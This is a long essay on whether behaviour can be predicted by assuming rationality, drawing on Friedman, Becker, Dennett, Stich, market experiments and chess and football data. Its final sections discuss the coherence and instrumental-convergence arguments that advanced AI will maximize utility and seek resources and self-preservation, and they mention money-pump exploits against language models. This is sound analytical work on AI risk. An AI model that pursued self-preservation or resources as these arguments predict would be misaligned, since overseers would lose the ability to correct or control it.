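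Average bread purchases also fall when shoppers buy out of habit. With the extra £15, anyone who used to buy up to 15 loaves can still afford the same shopping, but anyone who used to buy more has to cut back on something. If some of them cut back on bread and nobody else changes what they buy, the average falls.

Peck (2006) shows that the random shoppers' average demand is exactly that of a single consumer maximizing a standard utility function, which in this example is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of bottles. The result depends only on the average share of the budget spent on each good, so the possible splits need not be equally likely. A shopper who chose at random in the earlier two-day test would violate GARP one time in nine, but the average of many such shoppers never would. A record of total purchases could therefore be consistent even if none of the shoppers had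 consistent preferences.

In a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, Becker himself wrote that households behave as if they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, since the main evidence for the one supports the other equally well. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, trace how economists have since used his model, including to defend as-if arguments. The model is attractive because it allows a prediction about bread to be right even if the assumption about shoppers is mistaken, but this also means that a successful prediction gives little reason to believe that shoppers maximize anything.

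Becker also wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. The claim is right if it means that total demand falls when the price rises, but it does not follow that the bread reaches the people who value it most. Random shoppers will often take home things they would gladly swap. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker that somebody also has to set the price. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but if everyone did so, no one would change a price and the market could not reach equilibrium, so at least some people must be acting on purpose.

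### Traders who bid at random

Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how well a market would work when even the traders who set prices had no purpose. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices and a sale takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. The programs did not learn, remember or try to make money.

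Gode and Sunder compared programs that could bid anything with programs that could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. They measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. In their five markets, the restricted programs averaged between 97 and 100 per cent. Human traders in the same markets achieved between 90 and 100 per cent. The unrestricted programs did worse in every market, and in one they got less than half of the possible gains.

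A small example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose three buyers value an item at 100, 80 and 10, and three sellers can each supply one, at costs of 20, 50 and 90. The total gain is largest, at 110, when the buyers at 100 and 80 buy from the sellers at 20 and 50. Without the restriction, if prices can be anything up to 100, any bid has an even chance of meeting any offer. All six people eventually trade, and the total gain is only 30.

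With the restriction, the buyer at 10 can't trade with anyone. A random bid from the buyer at 100 has a 40 per cent chance of meeting a random offer from the seller at 20. The chance is 25 per cent for the seller at 50 and 5 per cent for the seller at 90, because that seller can only ask for between 90 and 100. The trades that create the most value are the most likely to happen, even though no trader is looking for them.

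Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives or intelligence. But how much intelligence a market needs can depend on an obscure rule. In the original market, each sale cancelled all the outstanding bids and offers, so everyone drew new random prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that the results depended crucially on this rule, which had gone unnoticed. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the fresh draws, the restriction on losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then improved efficiency sharply, whereas with fresh draws it had slightly reduced it.

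Models of random traders sometimes predict people's behaviour better than models of rational ones. A legal maximum price above the market price affects laboratory markets, although in theory it should not, since nobody wanted to charge that much anyway. Gode and Sunder's *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003) explains many of these departures from theory, though not all, with random traders. In Farmer's *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2003), a model with random orders explained 96 per cent of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices across eleven London shares.

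Traders' intelligence still matters for some market outcomes. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, reports that some important outcomes hardly depend on it, while others depend on it a great deal. Total efficiency doesn't measure who gets the money, which a trader would certainly care about. If the buyer who values the good at 100 trades with the seller whose cost is 20, the market is equally efficient whether she pays 95 or 25.

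### Starving peasants and political parties

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn generalized this kind of result in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They thought it was often better to treat rational choice theory as a theory about people's circumstances, though most philosophers had taken it to be about what goes on in people's heads. They found the theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*).

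Their examples include firms in a competitive market and political parties. A party that ignores votes soon loses elections, whereas nothing comparable happens to a voter who votes oddly, so a party's behaviour is much easier to predict. Another example comes from James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk above all. Because one bad harvest could kill such a family, an observer can infer from the family's position what its members want, without asking them.

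In these cases, one could replace the individuals without changing the behaviour. The next manager or party leader will face the same competitive environment, which will favour people whose psychology is compatible with it. Satz and Ferejohn did not deny that mental states exist or cause behaviour. A parent who makes sacrifices out of love may do just what someone calculating evolutionary fitness would have done. But Satz and Ferejohn warned against taking the theory's success with firms and parties as a discovery about human psychology, since the theory works best where psychology makes the least difference. Protevi adds a further danger, that people will treat those who do not behave as the theory predicts as faulty and redesign institutions to make them behave that way.

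Satz and Ferejohn's examples mix the effects of budgets and competition, which Becker's model keeps separate. A budget limits everyone's choices immediately, so a shopper with £60 cannot spend £70, even the first time she goes shopping. Competition takes time, and a bad manager may make bad decisions for years before the firm closes. If the rules or prices change, an economist who knows the new budget can use it to predict behaviour at once, but one who relies on competition has to wait for badly run firms to fail.

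### One person, or an unfamiliar place

Whether an explanation of past success supports a new prediction depends on what is being predicted. An economist who knows shoppers' budgets and the market rules can predict the average purchase of many shoppers well, but can predict very little about any one shopper. After the price of bread rose to £3 and each shopper received an extra £15, a shopper who chose at random could buy anything from no loaves to 25. A prediction of about 12.5 loaves is therefore excellent for the average but useless for an individual shopper.

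The survival of firms has a similar limitation. An economist can use it to predict which kinds of firm will become common, but a particular firm may be about to fail. It also supports predictions only about conditions like those the surviving firms have faced. When the petrol moved to another road, the travellers who had looked wise were soon stranded. A system's behaviour in the old conditions may not reveal what it will do in new ones, whether it was selected by a market, evolution or AI training.

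People can also learn, and learning is the best reason to expect good decisions from a particular person. But Alchian doubted that trial and error would usually lead to the best decision. For that to happen, people must be able to tell whether each attempt was better than the last, and every step towards the best position must be an improvement. He compared the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the learner can't even tell whether the last attempt was an improvement. A billiard player practises on tables that stay the same and sees the result of each shot within seconds, whereas a manager who builds a factory may wait ten years for the result while other conditions change.

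Friedman considered what a hypothesis's success in one area implies about its success in another. His example was basing-point pricing, a system in which all the sellers in an industry calculate delivery charges from the same agreed location. The hypothesis that firms seek returns by any means, including monopoly, may correctly predict which industries adopt this system, but it may not predict whether prosecutors can find letters and memoranda that prove a conspiracy. Friedman thought success at the first task should raise our confidence about the second, but that it was "much harder to say how much". That depends on how closely related the two tasks are, which people have to judge from experience with other theories.

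### How good is the record?

Friedman thought the best evidence for profit maximization was its long record of successful use, but he admitted that this record was "extremely hard to document" because it was scattered through memoranda, articles and monographs written to solve practical problems rather than to test the hypothesis. He regarded economists' continued use of the hypothesis, and the lack of any widely accepted alternative, as strong indirect evidence for it.

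The evidence is weaker than Friedman supposed. Economists could keep a hypothesis for other reasons, such as having all learned it as students, and Friedman observed that confidence in a hypothesis varies with training. He suggested that racial and religious discrimination by employers is closely related to the degree of monopoly in an industry, and expected economists to find this much more plausible than sociologists would. Becker's result is a more serious problem. If shoppers who choose at random also buy less bread when the price rises, even a thousand correct predictions that shoppers will do so barely support maximization. Only predictions that a rival hypothesis would have got wrong are worth counting, and Friedman's record does not separate these from the rest.

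Dennett was just as confident and had no figures either. He said that the stance works on people "almost all the time", and that we overlook this because we use it so effortlessly. He acknowledged that it cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell or which words a politician will use in a speech, and that it usually cannot predict which of half a dozen sensible moves a chess player will make. But it can give good reason to be confident that the trader will not buy shares in utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against the party.

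Dennett considered this vagueness a strength, because it allows people to string predictions together. Suppose the American secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has ever happened, anyone can predict that the president would meet the cabinet and fire him, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would write letters to the editor about the editorials. Each step is unsurprising, yet no physicist could have predicted any of them. The example is persuasive about people in well-known roles. Satz and Ferejohn would point out that a president in this situation has very little choice about what to do next.

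### Guessing a chess player's next move

Chess allows a much more exact test, because there are records of many millions of games and computers can find better moves than any human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues took positions from online games between amateurs and measured how often the human had played the move chosen by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The moves matched roughly 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and more often for stronger players.

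That is a good result for a method that assumes perfect play. With thirty legal moves, a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. A random choice among Dennett's half a dozen plausible moves would be right about 17 per cent of the time if the human always played one of them. Still, predicting the ideal player's move was wrong more than half the time.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a program called Maia to predict people's moves, with separate versions for different skill levels. Maia was right up to about 52 per cent of the time, and each version did best with players near the level it had learned from. Amateurs of similar strength therefore tend to make similar mistakes, so much of what looks like noise around the best move is regular, like the order that Brown found in what Jones had ignored. When the researchers later adjusted the program to a single player's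 past games, its accuracy for that player rose by a few percentage points.

The figures for Stockfish understate how well the assumption of rationality works, though. If three moves are equally good, a perfectly rational player might choose any of them, so even a perfect theory of rational play would predict the player's choice only a third of the time. A predictor can also forecast the result of a game instead of its moves. Under chess organizations' rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. Someone who knows only that both players want to win, and which of them is better, can therefore predict the result of such a game far more reliably than Stockfish predicts a single move.

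### Penalty kicks and card games

In a football penalty, the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. A kicker who always chose the same side would be easy to stop, so a rational kicker has to be unpredictable. Game theory can be used to predict exactly how often a rational kicker will choose each side. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested this prediction in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), using 1,417 penalties from professional matches. The table gives the percentage that were scored. A kicker's strong side is the side that is more natural to aim at, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right.

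| | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's weak side | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at the weak side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kicker aims at the strong side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

The kicker should choose the weak side just often enough that the goalkeeper does equally well on either side. If *k* is that frequency, then 58.3*k* + 92.9(1 − *k*) must equal 95.0*k* + 69.9(1 − *k*), which makes *k* about 38.5 per cent. The kickers chose their weak side 40.0 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, goalkeepers should choose the kicker's weak side 42.0 per cent of the time, and they chose it 42.3 per cent of the time. Few players could have done this algebra, and none needed it to play close to the predicted frequencies.

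These are averages over many players, and the random shoppers show that an average can be orderly even when individual behavior is not. Palacios-Huerta therefore looked at individual players with long records, and for most of them found no significant difference in success between the two sides. But this test is weak, because for a kicker with 40 recorded penalties it could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points between the sides.

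Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested whether professional footballers play as well in other games with similar mathematics. They had Spanish professionals play card games for money in a laboratory, including one with payoffs much like those of a penalty. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), they reported that the footballers played close to the optimal frequencies and that students did not. John Wooders reanalysed their data in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010) and found that footballers who had played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. Their overall frequencies were close to optimal, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could have exploited it.

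Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley repeated the experiment with American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), they reported that none of the four groups came close to optimal play. They thought the most likely explanation was that professionals could not transfer their skill at being unpredictable from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one. The result is most striking for the poker players, who make their living by being hard to read. An observer who had watched them only at the poker table, and had concluded that they choose optimally in games of this kind, would have wrongly predicted how they played in the experiment.

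## When does each method fail, and what does its author say to do then?

A prediction that assumes rationality can fail for several reasons, and an observer has to know which one before deciding what to change. In 1971 Dennett was ready to bet that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer "thirty-five" if he asked them what seven times five is. He had allowed for a few who would mishear, be difficult or misspeak. If forty gave some other answer, he would still win the bet and have nothing to revise.

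Suppose instead that three hundred say forty-five because they were sitting next to a noisy fan and thought the question was about nine times five. Dennett would lose the bet because he wrongly assumed that they knew what he had asked, even though they reasoned well. Now suppose that one mathematician has just come round from an anaesthetic and answers "Tuesday" to every question. Here the mistake is to assume that he is rational. That assumption can also fail for a person only in a particular situation, as it did for the poker players in the laboratory, even though they had heard the rules.

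The observer can tell these cases apart by asking again. Slips of the tongue mostly disappear at the second attempt. The people by the fan repeat their mistake, but forty-five is the right answer to the question they thought they heard, and they correct themselves once they see the question in writing. The man from the operating theatre still says "Tuesday" when he has the written question in front of him. One could defend his rationality by supposing he is joking, but this helps only if it predicts something else, such as that he will stop when someone offers him £100 for the right answer.

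Errors within the expected rate have causes too. A mathematician who misheard by chance has a false belief, just like the three hundred by the fan. Someone predicting the total can ignore that belief, but it matters for predicting that mathematician's answer.

### A ball dropped from an aeroplane

Friedman treated failures as information about where a hypothesis applies. He added a less obvious case to the ball dropped from a roof and the feather: a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. With *g* at 32 feet per second per second, the formula for falling bodies implies that the ball takes 25 seconds to reach 20,000 feet and is then falling at 800 feet per second. But air resistance increases as a real ball speeds up, and the ball soon stops accelerating. A baseball would take roughly twice as long as the formula implies to fall to 20,000 feet.

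The formula for falling bodies holds exactly in a vacuum, and air pressure at 20,000 feet is less than half that at sea level. Anyone who judged the formula by how close its assumption of a vacuum is to the truth would therefore wrongly trust it more for an object dropped from an aeroplane than for one dropped from a roof.

Friedman concluded that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work", not the other way round. He meant that to call the assumption false for the feather is only to say that the formula failed there, since "there is no air" is, taken literally, equally false for the ball. The two cases differ in whether the air affects the fall enough to spoil the prediction, which depends partly on how much accuracy the user needs, how well a rival theory does and what resources the extra accuracy would take.

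For the same reason, people can't tell from the assumption whether it will fail in a new case. Someone who has dropped only balls from roofs has no reason to expect a feather to fall differently. Friedman expected people to revise their account of where a hypothesis works as they gain experience. This is sensible when failures do little harm, but it means that a failure has to happen before anyone can learn from it.

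Physicists can do better, because they can use a more general theory that includes air resistance to work out which objects will fall slowly. Friedman noted that this theory came largely from attempts to explain the simple formula's errors. He had nothing as precise for firms, but his argument from survival can help identify where the hypothesis that they maximize returns is likely to fail. If firms that don't maximize their returns survive only on money from outside, an economist should trust the hypothesis less for a subsidized railway than for a market stall, even before testing it on either. An economist who knew only the hypothesis and its record, without this explanation of why it works, would not have that reason for caution.

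Friedman also did not think that one failure was a reason to abandon a hypothesis. He wanted critics to produce another that predicted better over an equally wide range of cases. Interviews can help them find one. The manager's answer, "I thought it was still 50", suggests the hypothesis that firms respond to last week's price. Her output can then be used to test it against the old hypothesis. If the price now rises from 60 to 70, the new hypothesis predicts that she will make 25 units this week, and the old one predicts 30.

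### An alarm clock in liquid helium

Dennett gave more definite instructions than Friedman. When a prediction fails, the observer first adjusts the ascribed beliefs and desires. If that does not work, the observer stops assuming rationality and moves to the design stance or, if that also fails, the physical stance.

Dennett's example of the last move is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. At room temperature, an observer can predict what the clock will do without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. At about −269°C, the observer has to know which it is, and also whether a battery would still give a current, what has happened to the oil and how far each metal part has shrunk.

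The observer can no longer assume that nothing is broken, and now has to do the work which that assumption saved under the design stance. Likewise, someone who gives up the intentional stance has to do the work saved by assuming that the design was good.

An observer can abandon the intentional stance gradually. Dennett imagined a creature that reasons correctly about some subjects and not others. It may believe that a predator is near and that it should hide from predators, and conclude that it should hide, yet fail to draw the same kind of conclusion about food. The observer can replace the general rule of logic with a separate rule for each subject. Each exception makes the predictions more cumbersome, until the observer is in effect describing how the creature works and no longer assuming that it is rational. In terms of real patterns, the short description now needs so many corrections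 that using it no longer saves anything.

People who deceive or contradict themselves raise a different difficulty. Suppose a man insists that his business is sound but quietly moves his savings into his wife's name. A strong realist would say that he either believes the business is sound or doesn't, even if no observer can tell which. Dennett thought that there may be no fact of the matter, and compared describing such a person's beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He reached a similar view about Ella, but two accounts worked well in her case, whereas none does for this man. His case also differs from that of the mathematicians by the fan, because the observer could find the belief that would have predicted their behavior correctly, and here there may be no such belief.

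An observer using the intentional stance gets no more warning of failure than one using Friedman's formula. Dennett said in 1971 that nobody can predict a system's lapses while assuming that it has none. But unlike Friedman, he tells the observer where to look next, though looking may take a lot of work.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Dennett had misdescribed how people respond to mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) describes a boy selling lemonade who gives a customer two cents too little change. Most customers would assume straight away that the boy isn't very good at sums, but according to Dennett they should first suspect that he has an odd belief about what a quarter is worth or that he wants to cheat.

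Stich objects that we predict and explain irrational behaviour all the time by ascribing beliefs and desires. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made an error working out a setting by hand, or because he forgot about the asteroid he could see through the window. A man with a severe allergy to chocolate buys and eats a chocolate bar, knowing it will give him a week of painful hives. But an ideally rational agent makes no errors of reasoning and has only the desires it ought to have. If "belief" and "desire" meant the states of such an agent, we could not give these ordinary explanations, and psychologists who study errors of reasoning would be talking nonsense.

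Stich used two factory workers to show which failures we find hard to understand. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a danger sign, but nobody could have seen that implication without a theorem proved six months later. Everyone accepts his excuse. Otto was supposed to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says that he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody accepts that, and people look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, but we can imagine ourselves in Oscar's position and not in Otto's.

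Stich concluded that we measure other people against ourselves rather than an ideal. When we say that someone believes there is milk in the fridge, we mean that they are in a state like the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "There is milk in the fridge." This explains why we can easily describe a child's bad arithmetic but struggle to describe what the insane believe. Stich also doubted that anyone knows what the ideal requires, for example whether a frog should believe, when a fly passes, that there is an insect on the right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth.

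Stich considered two responses open to Dennett. The first is that evolution has made us so nearly rational that our departures from rationality hardly matter. But evolution favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about poison, and may live longer as a result. The second is to describe imperfect agents, with particular limits on memory or reasoning, and find the one that fits. Stich preferred this but did not see why the perfect agent should remain the starting point. Dennett himself had doubts about the second approach, which he had compared to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves.

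### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He denied that rationality means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, or always being consistent. Oscar was therefore not irrational. Dennett declined to define rationality, and used the word as a general term of approval for good ways of thinking, whatever those turn out to be.

In Dennett's lemonade stand example, a glass costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. If the customer points this out, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologize and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we assume he thought the change was right, and an apology because we assume he wants to be honest. We also assume he can see that 25 minus 12 is 13. All these predictions treat him as rational. But it is much harder to say what he believed when he handed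 over the 11 cents. He may have thought that 25 minus 12 was 11, or that he was holding 13 cents. Dennett thought there need not be an answer. To explain the mistake, one would have to study how the boy does arithmetic, which means taking the design stance.

This explains well why people are still predictable after a mistake, because they reason well at most other points. But applying it to Oscar means giving up an important rule in *True Believers*, from the same year, that the predictor starts by assuming people believe all the implications of their beliefs. Without that rule, the predictor must judge which implications a sensible person would notice, and, as Stich said, that judgement comes largely from knowing people.

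The reply is weaker on predicting the mistakes themselves. Dennett's own example, which Stich quotes, is the prediction that a chess player will forget about a knight once the queen moves. Dennett thought such predictions rested on loose generalizations, and that anyone who made them rigorous would end up at the design stance or the physical stance. The chess program Maia is a useful test of this claim. It predicted amateurs' moves better than the assumption of perfect play did, and it learned from records of games, without any information about how brains work. Dennett could accept this, because he was willing to count knowledge of a person's habits of response as a kind of design stance. But that would mean ordinary people use the design stance whenever they expect a child to get a sum wrong, and that the assumption of rationality accounts for less of everyday prediction than he claimed.

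Stich therefore seems right about how we ascribe beliefs to one another. His method is much less useful for a creature whose mistakes are unlike ours, since we can't tell what we would do in its place. Dennett expected Martians to say that seven times five is thirty-five, and an observer who knew nothing else about them could at least start with that prediction.

### One bar of chocolate, three explanations

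Stich and Dennett both assume that an observer can recognize a mistake. To do that, the observer has to know what the person wanted, and usually infers that from the person's actions by assuming they chose sensibly. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) argues that Dennett's way of ascribing rationality is circular for similar reasons, and that his appeal to evolution does not help.

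Some AI researchers hope to build machines that learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed mathematically that a machine that doesn't know in advance how rational people are can't do this just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior.

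They split an explanation of behaviour into a goal *R* and a planner *p*. The goal gives each action in each situation a value. The planner turns a goal into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An explanation fits the behaviour π when *p*(*R*) = π. At least three explanations then fit Smith's purchase.

| Smith is | Value of eating the chocolate | Value of leaving it | How he chooses |
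|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Perfectly anti-rational, with goal −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |
| Acting by reflex, with no goal | 0 | 0 | Eats chocolate whatever the values |

All three Smiths eat the chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the goal. For example, Smith might care only about becoming a concert pianist but have a planner that makes him eat chocolate anyway.

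Watching Smith for longer doesn't help, although it did with Tony and the two pizzerias. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what Smith would do in every possible situation, and the three explanations still agree in all of them.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify what Smith wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any correct account of Smith's goal and biases can be used to work out his behaviour, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table, for instance by giving a value of 1 to whatever he does, as in Shah's construction. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so an accurate account of what Smith wants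 is about as simple as one on which he wants the opposite. This assumes a programming language in which such instructions are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account we would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to include how far each choice fell short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include how much of each price was a mistake, which we cannot work out from the prices alone.

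A common compromise is to assume that people are rational apart from random errors. In the formula that Gao and colleagues used for choices between lotteries, for example, people choose the better of two options more than half the time. If Smith mistakenly buys chocolate on 18 visits out of 20, the formula will almost certainly treat this regular mistake as a preference and imply that he is better off with the chocolate and the hives.

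None of this need matter for predicting Smith. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the case to a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions, so a physicist could use either theory. Friedman could say the same about Smith. But a friend who wants to help Smith has to choose between the explanations, because on one Smith would welcome another chocolate bar and on another he would be grateful if somebody hid it. The explanations also predict different behaviour if his way of choosing changes. If treatment made Smith perfectly good at getting what he wants, he would keep eating chocolate if his goal were *R* and stop if it were −*R*.

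Dennett advises the observer to start from perfect rationality and revise downward. If the observer may attribute any goal to Smith, there is never a reason to revise, since Smith is perfectly rational if he wanted exactly what he got. Revision starts only because Dennett also fixes some desires in advance, including the absence of pain, which makes a week of hives for one chocolate bar look like a mistake. Even then, the observer can either lower the estimate of Smith's rationality or suppose that he wants chocolate more than most people do. Dennett's order of revision favours the second option, while Stich calls the desire irrational, and the observer can't tell from Smith's behaviour who is right.

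Dennett has a good reply to the anti-rational explanation. Part of what it means to want something is to tend to act in ways that get it, so a creature that always did the opposite would not have those wants. This reply rules out the explanation based on the meaning of "want", not on anything the observer saw. It doesn't settle how much Smith wants chocolate or how bad he is at resisting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Dennett based his assumptions about people and animals on their biological needs, and his assumptions about a chess computer on its purpose. An observer can't use a machine's intended purpose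 to find out whether the machine has the goal its makers intended.

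## Do arguments that advanced AI will maximize utility rest on Friedman or on Dennett?

Writers on AI risk use two well-known arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave without knowing their goals. The coherence argument is that a capable system will act as if it maximized expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. The instrumental convergence argument is that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation, so an advanced AI will probably seek them. The coherence argument closely resembles Friedman's reasoning about firms, while the convergence argument follows Dennett's procedure for predicting a rational agent. People often combine the two, as if the coherence argument showed that advanced AI systems will be the kind of agents the convergence argument assumes.

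### Three coins for nothing

Suppose a collector owns painting A and has 10 coins. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she will always pay 1 coin to swap her painting for one she prefers. A dealer who knows this offers her three swaps.

| Swap | She now has | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

She preferred each new painting to the one she gave up, but she ends up with her original painting and 3 fewer coins. The dealer can then repeat the trades. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

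The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, developed it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) set out the argument premise by premise and concluded that it fails. The argument relies on a theorem about four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
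- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of A to a 50 per cent chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same, and likewise for other probabilities.

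An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. The collector violates transitivity. The argument then needs further steps.

| Step in the coherence argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An agent that violates an axiom is open to a guaranteed loss | Decision theory, from neither Friedman nor Dennett |
| Advanced AI will not be open to such losses | A claim about selection, like Friedman's about failing firms |
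| An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility | A theorem |
| So advanced AI will choose as if it maximized expected utility | An as-if hypothesis |
| Knowing this will help people predict what it does | True only if somebody adds a goal |

Bales noted that the claim that advanced AI will maximize utility could mean that AI systems will contain probabilities and utilities and calculate with them, or only that they will act as if they did. He chose the weaker reading because the difference does not matter for prediction. Friedman similarly argued that economists could predict what businessmen do by treating them as if they maximized profit, even if the businessmen had never heard of marginal cost.

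The dealer ruins agents that stray too far from maximizing, as competition does in Friedman's argument. A system could escape the dealer by calculating, by having consistent habits or by luck. But Friedman was explaining firms that had already survived, whereas the coherence argument is about systems that nobody has built, so it needs a reason to expect that developers will get rid of exploitable systems. Bales identified three pressures in that direction: developers work hard to make systems more capable, they keep the most capable ones, and AI will help to improve its own successors.

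### Company boards and circular preferences

The first premise has a gap, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example Bales could offer is an agent that will not accept any risk of a particular outcome. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might act like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. One can repair the argument by using a model without continuity, or by keeping continuity as a convenient simplification, which Friedman would presumably have been happy with.

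The premise that AI will avoid exploitation is harder to defend. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those of Guala's committee. Democracies can also have circular preferences as governments change. Friedman expected competition to produce maximizing firms, but it has left many with exploitable boards, which is awkward for anyone who relies on him. Intelligence may not help either. Bales cites evidence that many animals roughly satisfy the axioms while people violate them in various ways, perhaps because drawing finer distinctions makes it harder to keep preferences consistent.

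An exploitable agent also loses nothing until somebody exploits it. The dealer has to know what the collector prefers, have the other paintings available and want to cheat her. Consistent preferences would not protect her from forgeries, threats or a dealer who knows more about the art market. A developer who wants an AI to keep its money might do better to teach it about finance than to make its preferences consistent.

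Consistency also has drawbacks. With only 300 yes-or-no facts to consider, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states of the world, so no system can calculate the expected utility of its options by checking every state. It can use a coarser description or approximate, but it then loses some detail or some consistency. If an AI with the collector's preferences trains a consistent successor, it also has to reverse one of those preferences, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay a coin to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider worse than doing nothing.

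Developers do not need to remove every inconsistency before releasing a system, as present language models show. *Revealed Rationality* cites Tak and colleagues, who in 2026 found widespread violations of the axioms, and Chadwick and colleagues, who in 2025 pointed out that people can use such inconsistencies to build money pumps against the models. Tak and colleagues also found that models that reasoned more before answering complied with the axioms much better, so greater capability may still bring greater consistency.

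Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, namely that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, most strongly in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This is very close to Friedman's practice of claiming success only for a stated class of phenomena. Katja Grace, arguing against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), also defends the idea of such a pressure. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), adds the condition that the system must already be at least minimally goal-directed.

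With that condition, the argument is no longer Friedman's, in which the exploitable agent disappears. An agent that already cares about its coins has a reason to stop trading in circles once it notices that it is losing them, even if no dealer ever ruins it. To predict that it will stop, we have to say what it wants and what it has noticed, which means taking the intentional stance.

Even a perfect maximizer may be unpredictable, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Bales suggests narrowing down the possible utility functions by studying how developers train AI now, or by assuming that the functions will be fairly simple. He accepts that we may then learn more from this knowledge than from the expected utility model.

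### The egg and the album

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem connects expected utility with exploitation in the way Omohundro and Yudkowsky supposed. The theorem about the four axioms has nothing to do with exploitation. Other theorems are about inconsistent beliefs and put no limit on what a person may prefer. For example, someone who thinks that rain and no rain are each 60 per cent likely will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, and is certain to lose 20p. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding needlessly bad strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

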